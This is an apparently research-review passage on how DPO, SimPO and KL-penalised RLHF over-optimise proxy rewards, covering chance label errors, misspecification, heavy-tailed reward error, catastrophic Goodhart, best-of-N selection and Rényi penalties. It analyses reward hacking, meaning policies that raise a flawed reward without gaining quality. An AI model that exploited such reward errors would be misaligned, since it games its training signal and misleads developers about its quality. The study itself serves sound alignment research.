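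Suppose responses A and B have a true reward of 1 and response C has a true reward of 0. The initial model gives each a probability of one third, so its average true reward is 0.67. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B, split evenly, and a single comparison of A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If C wins, the loss keeps falling as C's score rises relative to A's, and there is no other comparison of C to limit the rise. B's score stays level with A's.

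Rashidinejad and Tian restrict each response's logit to between 0 and 1, so in this example C's logit ends at 1 and the others end at 0. C's probability rises to 58% and the average true reward falls to 0.42, although the best policy within the same limits would reach 0.84. The KL divergence from the initial model is only 0.12 nats. The result is the same for every positive β, because β changes how fast the loss falls but not its direction.

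Reversing the true rewards, so that C is worth 1 and A and B are worth 0, shows the second error. The initial model is already the best one allowed and gives C a probability of 58%. With the same comparisons, A beats C by chance 27% of the time. If it does, C's logit falls to 0 and the others rise to 1, which cuts C's probability to 16% and the average true reward to 0.16. C is the best response, but it then has a very low implicit reward because of a single label.

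Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and SimPO can make both Type I and Type II errors however large the dataset is. In the cases they construct, the trained policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.15 (Type I) or 0.1 (Type II) with a probability of at least 10%. This probability can stay as high when the dataset grows, partly because a comparison that occurs with frequency 1/N has at least a 37% chance of appearing exactly once among N comparisons.

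Extreme rewards are also more likely when the data contains few comparisons of a pair. If a pair is compared only once and the logits have no limit, training pushes the margin towards infinity in favour of whichever response won. In a dataset of many pairs, each compared once and with a true reward difference of 1, about 27% of these margins would favour the worse response. An extreme margin can therefore reflect a lack of evidence about the pair as easily as a large difference in quality.

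### The wrong order from unlimited data

More labels would correct these chance errors, but not the error that Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the true reward may not match any implicit reward that the model can represent, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

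With unlimited labels, DPO chooses the expressible reward r that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(true preference probability ‖ preference probability implied by r)

where the sum runs over pairs and n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares y with y′. If the true reward is expressible, the minimum is zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and it fits the most frequent comparisons best.

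Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, where training starts, all three are equally likely. Raising θ favours the first response and lowering it favours the second, while the third stays in between. No value of θ can therefore rank the responses by true reward, which would put the third last.

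Suppose most comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better, so DPO raises θ to fit these comparisons. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best of the three. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens when the first and third are paired more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs. With a ratio of 100 to 1 and β = 1, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 10%, and the average true reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, DPO would lower θ and favour the second.

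Every response in this example is well covered, every label follows the true rewards, and the optimisation is exact. RLHF with an accurate separate reward model would not lower the average reward, even with the same limited policy. Large language models are much more flexible than a policy with one parameter, and it is unclear how much misspecification distorts their rewards. Gopalan and colleagues' modified method gives each training response an extra variable to account for what the policy cannot express. It beat DPO in their tests on three models. This result is consistent with their explanation, but the extra variables could also help in other ways.

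### What the highest scores reveal

All of these errors matter more when a system picks the response with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so good average accuracy helps little if the scores are unreliable at the top.

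For responses that are simply right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response with score s is right:

log-odds(right | s) = log-odds(right) + log(p₁(s)/p₀(s))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the densities of scores among right and wrong responses. Suppose half of all responses are right, and each score is a random error that does not depend on quality, plus 1 if the response is right or 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the chance that a response is right at each of three scores.

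| Distribution of the error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Exponential on both sides, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 75% | 68% | 55% |

A normal error of 20 is so much rarer than one of 19 that a response scoring 20 is almost certainly right. With exponential tails, an error one unit larger is always rarer by the same factor, e. With a heavy tail, an error of 20 is almost as common as one of 19, so the score is weak evidence of quality and the chance that the response is right falls back towards the average of 50%. Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold generally when quality is bounded and errors are independent. The heavy-tailed case also underlies catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy trained with a KL penalty gains reward without gaining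 quality.

Extreme scores can be more misleading when the errors depend on response quality. Suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong responses, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. Right responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. At a score of 2, 67% of responses are right. At a score of 5, only 1.5% are, because the scores of wrong responses are more spread out and make up nearly all of the extreme scores.

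Gui and colleagues show that, in general, the group of responses with the heaviest tail dominates the highest scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the largest scale dominates. Quality determines which group dominates only if both shape and scale match. In one of their simulations, a score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-N eventually got worse as N increased.

Such failures were uncommon in tests on real data, which covered 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were right less often than the average response, and all six involved writing code. For one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest when it chose between two responses and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32.

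Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting N would help. Comparing the accuracy of the top-scoring responses with the average worked well (AUC 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), as did ordinary ranking accuracy (0.97). The spread of the score's tail did not work (0.36), so the shape of a reward distribution alone is a poor guide to whether its highest values are trustworthy.

### From scoring models to implicit rewards

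Both parts of the analysis apply to implicit rewards, because Bayes' rule works for any score and best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. The table's three patterns may not hold for them, because those patterns require errors that are independent of quality. An implicit reward's errors depend on wording and coverage, which may differ between good and poor responses.

The real-data results cover only separate scoring models, so they do not show how often the highest implicit rewards belong to poor responses, or whether implicit rewards would also be least reliable on code. Answering these questions would require implicit rewards for many responses to problems with checkable answers, with one set of responses sampled from the reference model and another from the trained policy.

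Whether DPO's implicit reward can have a heavy right tail depends on which model generates the responses. Under the reference model, the right tail is always light, so if true quality is bounded, the error cannot have a heavy right tail either. This rules out the heavy-tailed row of the table. Poor responses could still have a wider right tail than good ones. If training has concentrated the policy on one bad answer, that answer has the highest reward, and best-of-N will select it whenever the reference model produces it. Under the policy itself, the right tail can be heavy, so heavy-tailed error is no longer ruled out.

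## Can heavy-tailed reward error defeat a KL penalty?

In theory, heavy-tailed reward error can defeat a KL penalty. If the error has a heavy right tail under the reference model, a policy can gain any amount of reward without becoming more useful, while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The result matters because, according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. It does not apply directly to DPO's implicit reward, whose right tail is always light under the reference model, but reusing that reward in later training can cause a similar failure.

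### How catastrophic Goodhart works

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. They prove that if U has a heavy right tail and a finite mean under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The proof uses a high threshold t and raises the probability that the reward U exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c. It does this by multiplying the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one factor and those of all other responses by another. The mean reward rises by about c or more, because all the added probability goes to rewards above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). In a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls to zero as the threshold rises.

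If true utility has light tails, a small KL divergence from the reference model can change mean utility only slightly, and the change vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. In that case, if the error has a heavy tail, policies can reach arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while their mean utility stays arbitrarily close to the reference model's.

For example, suppose the error follows a Pareto law, with P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t of at least 1. Its mean is 2. Under the reference model, one response in 100 million has an error above 10,000, and the average error among those responses is 20,000. Now let a policy raise their share to one in 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. The mean error becomes 0.001 × 20,000 + 0.999 × 2, or about 22. The cost is

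KL = 0.001 · log(10^(−3)/10^(−8)) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

The same KL divergence allows only a small increase in the mean of a normally distributed reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that K nats can raise this mean by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the reward's standard deviation. If true utility is normally distributed, the policy in the example, at 0.0105 nats, can therefore change mean utility by at most 0.145 standard deviations, however utility and error are related.

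Higher thresholds give even more reward per nat of KL divergence. With a threshold of 100 million, raising the chance of exceeding it from 10^(−16) to 10^(−4) lifts the mean error to about 20,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.0027 nats. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any β. The failure would also be hard to notice, because 9,999 of every 10,000 responses would look like the reference model's.

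### Which results need independence?

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The table summarises their results for both kinds. The first row assumes that utility has a light tail, and the rows for light-tailed error assume that utility has no upper limit.

| Error | Optimisation | Must error and utility be independent? | Result |
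|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | KL divergence close to zero | No | Reward can grow without limit while utility stays near its starting level |
| Light-tailed | KL penalty, with β falling to zero | Yes | Utility grows without limit |
| Heavy-tailed, with a much heavier tail than utility | Rising reward threshold | Yes | Utility falls back to its average |
| Lighter-tailed than any exponential | Rising reward threshold | Yes | Utility grows without limit |

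Independence helps because the KL-penalised optimum weights each response by e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), where U is the proxy reward, V is true utility and X is the error. If X and V are independent, the factor e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of utility, so the policy is as useful as if developers had optimised true utility directly with the same β. If utility is standard normal, its mean rises from 0 to 1/β.

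This argument holds only if the average of e^(U/β) is finite. It is finite for every β only if the reward's tail is lighter than any exponential. If the tail is exponential with scale 1, which still counts as light, the penalised objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less.

Without independence, light tails do not guarantee a good outcome. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right responses and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. At the KL-penalised optimum, the log-odds of a right response are 1/β − 1.5/β². The share of right responses is 54% at β = 3, 38% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.5.

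Selecting for higher reward can stop improving utility even when the error averages zero at every level of utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, reward is utility plus error, and utility is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from responses with utility in that range. Kwa and colleagues say that average utility above a reward threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because responses with higher utility within the range need less error to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since utility stops growing.

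*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier Alignment Forum post on the same idea, assumed throughout that the error is independent of utility. According to a reply in its discussion, the aim was to study regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Earlier work had already shown that pursuing one goal can damage another, and the post added that optimisation can fail even when the error and utility are independent. The word "catastrophic" alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability it had learned. Similarly, the policy loses its gains but ends up no worse than it started.

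The optimistic results about light tails require error and utility to be independent, so forum commenters' objection that the theory predicts almost nothing without independence is fair for those results. The result about small KL divergences requires only light-tailed utility. If utility is heavy-tailed too, a small KL divergence no longer limits how much average utility can change, and the outcome depends on whether the responses with the largest errors are good or bad.

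### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training will reach them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case utility could also rise.

They consider the failure more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a target, because improving quality and exploiting reward errors then both use up the same limited divergence. Suppose utility is standard normal and, independently of it, one response in 100 million has a reward error of 10,000. With a cap of 0.0105 nats, the policy with the highest reward uses almost all of the allowed divergence to raise that response's share to about one in 1,000. Utility rises by only 0.001 standard deviations, compared with 0.145 without the flawed response.

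Another risky design applies a bounded function to the average reward. Once the average is high enough, further reward adds almost nothing, so the best policies reduce the KL divergence and lose their utility gains. Bounding the reward of each response prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce errors when large values are real. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, developers clip a trading agent's profits, which removes any incentive to consider huge gains and losses.

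### Are the rewards of real models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two explicit reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B Chat also looked approximately normal, and their exponential Q–Q plot indicated a light tail. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20 for part of the range, which would match a power law with an exponent of 5, but it fluctuated elsewhere. The Llama responses are the more relevant test because a useful policy does not start out writing random tokens.

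Samples of this size cannot reveal very rare exceptions. If a reward were normal except for one response in 100 million with a score of 10,000, a sample of 16,000 would almost certainly look normal. A policy could still raise that response's share to one in 1,000 and gain 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's responses, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. With normally distributed rewards, the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations. They caution that a stronger search might find higher scores. They also note that a light-tailed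 reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, because heavy tails in utility and error could cancel.

When responses are very short, it is possible to score all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. For a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the highest scores were close together, between about 3.9 and 4.6, while the lowest were below −9. This search rules out a hidden extreme score among one-token answers to that prompt, but there are vastly more possible longer responses, and one of those could still have an extreme score.

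A larger study measured how scores vary among right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied six reward models to sets of 10,000 responses per problem, most of them in mathematics. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, they tested how well various distributions fitted the scores of responses from Pythia 12B:

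| Distribution | Passed the test, right answers | Passed the test, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 23% |
| Skew-normal | 65% | 43% |
| Student's t (can be heavy-tailed) | 44% | 27% |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | 23% | 0% |

Allowing for asymmetry improved the fit much more than allowing for heavy tails. This is evidence against heavy tails, but not strong evidence, because the test measures the fit of the whole distribution and the most extreme scores have little influence on the result.

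Yano and colleagues also found the kind of dependence that makes light-tailed error dangerous. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset that they tabulated, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong answers start to dominate the highest scores when the number of samples reaches

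n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model on school maths problems, their averages give an n* of roughly 120. For the same model on harder problems answered by Pythia 12B, the two variances are 19 and 20, and n* is far larger than any number of samples that anyone could draw. A larger variance among wrong answers is therefore a practical problem only if the difference is substantial.

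With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, increasing the number of samples from 32 to 8,192 raised accuracy over all problems from 32.6% to 37.3%, but lowered it from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems that Yano and colleagues identified as cases of reward hacking. They selected those problems because more sampling made the results worse, so the size of the fall does not show how common such failures are.

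The amount of preference data also limits what optimisation can achieve when rewards are light-tailed. In a model with normally distributed true rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain from M comparisons and K nats is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, a KL divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise this limit, so further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The value of p is hard to measure for real text, so the formula does not provide a ready-made KL budget. But the square-root-of-logarithm pattern fitted their experiments well, with an R² of 97% to 99% for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model.

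### Does the theorem apply to DPO?

Besides ruling out the heavy right tail that the theorem requires, the definition of the DPO reward gives an exact limit on how much reward a KL budget can buy. For any policy ρ, the average implicit reward is

E_ρ[r] = β · KL(ρ ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(ρ ‖ π) ≤ β · KL(ρ ‖ π_ref)

The mean implicit reward is therefore at most β per nat of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the 0.0105 nats that raised the mean error by 20 in the Pareto example would allow a mean implicit reward of at most 0.001. If developers optimise the implicit reward with a KL penalty of the same strength β, the best policy is π, which they already have.

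DPO can still learn from flawed labels, and the right tail of the implicit reward would not reveal the problem. Suppose preferences follow a score that overrates one response by 10,000, and the reference model produces this response once in 100 million samples. With unlimited data and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it almost every time, so the policy has failed completely. Yet the response's implicit reward is only 0.1 × log(10^8), or 1.84, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The normalising constant moves the error to the left tail, where ordinary responses have rewards near −10,000.

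Two features of real preference data make this outcome less likely. First, a dataset of ordinary size would probably not contain such a rare response, whereas reinforcement learning can produce one by chance while generating text. Second, labels record which response won but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that leads by 7 points loses about one comparison in 1,000, so 1,000 straight wins could result from a lead of 10 or 10,000. The labels therefore omit most of the information about the size of an extreme error, but because they consistently favour one response, they still push the margin upwards.

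### Reusing an implicit reward at a smaller β

An implicit reward is calibrated to the β used in training. Developers sometimes reuse the reward to score responses in later training, as Lin and colleagues did, and a different KL penalty then changes what it favours. If the new penalty has strength β′, the optimal policy is

π′(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β′)

Halving β squares the probability ratios. Suppose the reference model gives two possible responses probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and DPO has changed these to 0.9 and 0.1. Squaring raises the rare response's ratio from 100 to 10,000 and lowers the common response's ratio from 0.90 to 0.81. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives weights of 10 and 0.81, so the rare response's probability rises from 10% to about 92.5%. The KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.37 to 6.1 nats. With a third of the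 original β, the rare response's probability would exceed 99.9%.

Reusing the reward may improve the policy if raters prefer the rare response. But if the response gained its probability by winning a single comparison by chance, reusing the reward makes an occasional mistake the policy's usual answer.

Starting again from the trained policy π has the same effect, even with the same β. If developers make π the new reference model and keep the old implicit reward, the optimum is proportional to π · (π/π_ref), which again gives the rare response a share of 92.5%. The relevant tail is then the reward's tail under π, which can be heavy on the right. Catastrophic Goodhart can therefore affect an implicit reward in a second round of training, even though it could not in the first.

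The Rényi divergence measures how safe it is to reduce β. With α = β/β′, the weights in the formula for π′ add up to the reference model's average of (π/π_ref)^α, whose logarithm is (α − 1) · D_α(π ‖ π_ref). In the two-response example, the order-2 divergence is 2.38 nats, over six times the KL divergence. If the log-ratio has a heavy right tail under π, D_α is infinite for every α above 1, so reducing β even slightly leaves the penalised objective without a maximum. With finitely many strings, a maximum always exists, but the policy that reaches it may produce little except the most extreme responses.

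### Rényi-regularised training

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the Rényi divergence during training instead of the KL divergence. Raising a tiny probability by a large factor increases the Rényi divergence much more than the KL divergence. The table gives the divergence, in nats, of three policies for the Pareto error.

| Error threshold | Chance of exceeding it | Mean error | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 3 |
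|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^(−8) → 10^(−3) | 22 | 0.0105 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 1 million | 10^(−12) → 10^(−5) | 22 | 0.00015 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| 100 million | 10^(−16) → 10^(−4) | 20,000 | 0.0027 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

For the same mean error, a higher threshold lowers the KL divergence, leaves the order-2 divergence unchanged and raises the order-3 divergence. Limiting the order-3 divergence therefore removes the advantage of seeking increasingly rare responses.

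The optimal policy also has a different form. With a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, Zhang and colleagues prove that it satisfies

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ∝ max(r(x, y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

where the threshold t depends on the budget. If the budget is large enough, the policy instead puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, a reward lead of 100 multiplies a response's odds by e^100. With a Rényi limit of order 2, a response 100 points above the threshold gets only 100 times the weight of a response 1 point above it. At order 3, it gets 10 times the weight. Order 2 corresponds to χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), a relative of DPO.

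Very high rewards have limited influence because the weights grow as a power of the reward rather than exponentially. Zhang and colleagues instead credit the truncation at t with limiting the influence of extreme rewards, but the truncation removes responses with low rewards.

The formula requires the reward to have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1) under the reference model. For the Pareto error, α must therefore be above 2. When α = 3, Hölder's inequality limits the mean error to 2.52 · e^(2D/3), where D is the Rényi divergence, so a fixed budget for D no longer permits unlimited error.

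Zhang and colleagues' own guarantee covers sub-Weibull rewards, which exclude power laws. It states that the average reward can rise by at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C and θ are the scale and parameter of the sub-Weibull tail, and c depends on α and θ. The bound is finite for any fixed budget but very loose. With θ = 0.5, α = 2 and the constants in their theorem, it allows a rise of about 335 times C even when the divergence is zero and the true rise must be zero. The guarantee also concerns the proxy reward alone, so it rules out unlimited inflation without promising any gain in utility.

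Best-of-N selection has a similar built-in safeguard because it can multiply the probability of any response by at most N. Its Rényi divergence of every order is therefore at most log N. With N = 64, the KL divergence is at most 3.2 nats, and a response with an original probability of one in 100 million becomes at most 64 times as likely. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 3.2 nats could produce that response about 20% of the time.

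Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B with reinforcement learning, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold reward. The proxy's scores looked light-tailed, so the team made them heavy-tailed by raising each score's absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. A power of 1 left the scores unchanged. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256, while a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

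With the KL penalty and heavier-tailed rewards, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues observed a similar contrast when a policy learned to exploit weaknesses in an unmodified reward model.

The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-N would make the same choices at every power. Gui and colleagues' measure of how true quality varies with score rank would not change either. The collapse under KL therefore comes from the sizes of the rewards, not from worse rankings. But besides making the tails heavier, the transformation nearly erases the differences between ordinary responses with scores between −1 and 1, and either effect could have contributed to the collapse.

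The comparison also doesn't separate the type of penalty from its strength. All the runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the Rényi penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty for any given policy. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Rényi runs with heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards and again found no collapse, but they reported only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Without a KL run for comparison, this check can't show that the Rényi penalty was what prevented collapse.

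The Rényi penalty is useful because it is sensitive to rare responses, but this sensitivity also makes the divergence difficult to estimate from samples. In the first row of the Pareto table, the order-2 divergence of 4.6 nats comes almost entirely from one response in 1,000. A batch of 128 responses would contain none of these rare responses 88% of the time, and the estimated divergence would then be close to zero.

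## How does over-optimisation appear in DPO and SimPO?

In both DPO and SimPO, the quality of a model's responses can rise and then fall during training. This fall often doesn't show up in the training loss or in the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. In SimPO, that share can keep rising while the responses get worse.

### The curve for explicit reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern for the explicit reward models of RLHF. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those pairs, and optimised a language model against each proxy.

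As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20 nats, and the gold reward is back at its starting level at 148 nats. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier. It limited how far the policy moved, but at a given KL divergence the gold reward was no higher than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

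If the proxy's errors had been independent normal noise, a normally distributed gold reward would have kept rising. The gold reward fell instead, so the errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the quality of the response. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they did not vary the distribution of the errors.

### The rise and fall in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it over-optimises in the same way as methods that have one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss falls to zero once the reward margin reaches 1. For each combination of model and method they tried seven values of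 β, since a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones, and they used the win rate as the gold reward.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With a small β, most runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch and got worse as training continued, while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch was only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues tested four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

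The smallest model reached the highest KL divergences for a given β, had low win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss has no gradient beyond a finite margin, so over-optimisation does not require an infinite optimum. A finite margin can still be large, since a margin of 1 requires the log-ratios to differ by 10 nats at β = 0.1 and by 100 nats at β = 0.01.

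The curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted the win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as their curve. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but don't favour their formula over the quadratic in d.

Longer summaries explain only part of the decline. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised when the loss included a correction for length. Rafailov and colleagues also tried to predict the log-ratio of a model's own summaries from their length alone. The prediction worked much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simpler features of the data, such as length.

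### Why the loss and the ranking accuracy miss the decline

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. There was no clear relationship among models of the same size.

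They attribute over-optimisation to the data constraining the policy too little, since the loss permits policies that give most of their probability to responses outside the dataset. Conflicting labels make the loss-minimising margin finite, but the loss still permits such policies. Suppose A beats B once, B beats A once and the reference model makes them equally likely. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities, however much probability goes to an unseen response C.

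In a small experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to choose paths through a tree with three branches at each step. They first fine-tuned it on three paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy, differing results, as one would expect if many policies reach the same loss. The experiment does not show how much of the decline in the language models came from this shift in probability.

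A model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rate against the fall in the log-probability of held-out preferred responses, and the win rate again rose before it fell. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) reports a similar trade-off. In its experiments, higher likelihoods went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower ones made the output more diverse and helped the model in unfamiliar situations. Mild likelihood displacement alone is therefore a poor reason to stop training.

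### Later tests of DPO

Later work has found the same pattern in other models. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC in a check on Gemma 2 2B with the Anthropic HH conversations. Pipano and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries by a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with those of its starting model. By the second epoch, the trained model won well under half of the comparisons.

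Win rate peaks at different points in different training runs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose over the first epochs and then dropped. A rule such as stopping after a quarter of an epoch would have ended that run too soon. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best model either.

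*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) again used summaries, but judged them with a gold reward model instead of GPT-4. At β = 0.01, most of the earlier methods it tested still over-optimised despite their added regularisation, though χPO did not. The decline therefore does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge.

### SimPO's target margin

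The clearest early evidence of over-optimisation in SimPO comes from the target margin γ. Meng and colleagues trained their Mistral-Base model with several values of γ. As γ increased, the reward ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell.

A moderate γ helps, but how much depends on the starting model. Setting γ to zero lowered Mistral-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.2 percentage points (from 32.1% to 30.9%), about a quarter of the drop for Mistral-Base.

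The two measures can diverge because ranking accuracy ignores the size of a margin, while training with a larger γ keeps widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The target gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses is γ/β nats per token. At β = 2, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 0.5 nats per token to this target, or 50 nats in total for two responses of 100 tokens each. The model can only widen the gap by changing the same probabilities it uses to generate text.

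Meng and colleagues credit SimPO's advantage over DPO partly to its more accurate ranking of held-out pairs. Their own experiment limits that explanation, because once γ passed some value, ranking kept improving while output got worse. A larger γ also flattens the distribution of margins and makes the preferred responses less likely, so the experiment does not show which of the three changes made the output worse.

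### SimPO as entropy-regularised learning

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect SimPO to a different training objective, in which a bonus for entropy replaces the KL penalty:

E[r(x, y)] + λ · H(π)

Here the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log π(y|x) + λ log Z(x). The Z(x) term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as in DPO, which leaves a reward of λ times the total log-probability.

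This is SimPO's loss without length normalisation or a target margin. Çağatan and Akgün add both afterwards as practical fixes, so the derivation supports omitting the reference model but not the two additions.

Over a finite set of responses, maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. SimPO's entropy bonus therefore acts like a KL penalty whose reference model makes every string equally likely. SimPO loses the pull towards a fluent language model that DPO's penalty provides, and the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards random text instead.

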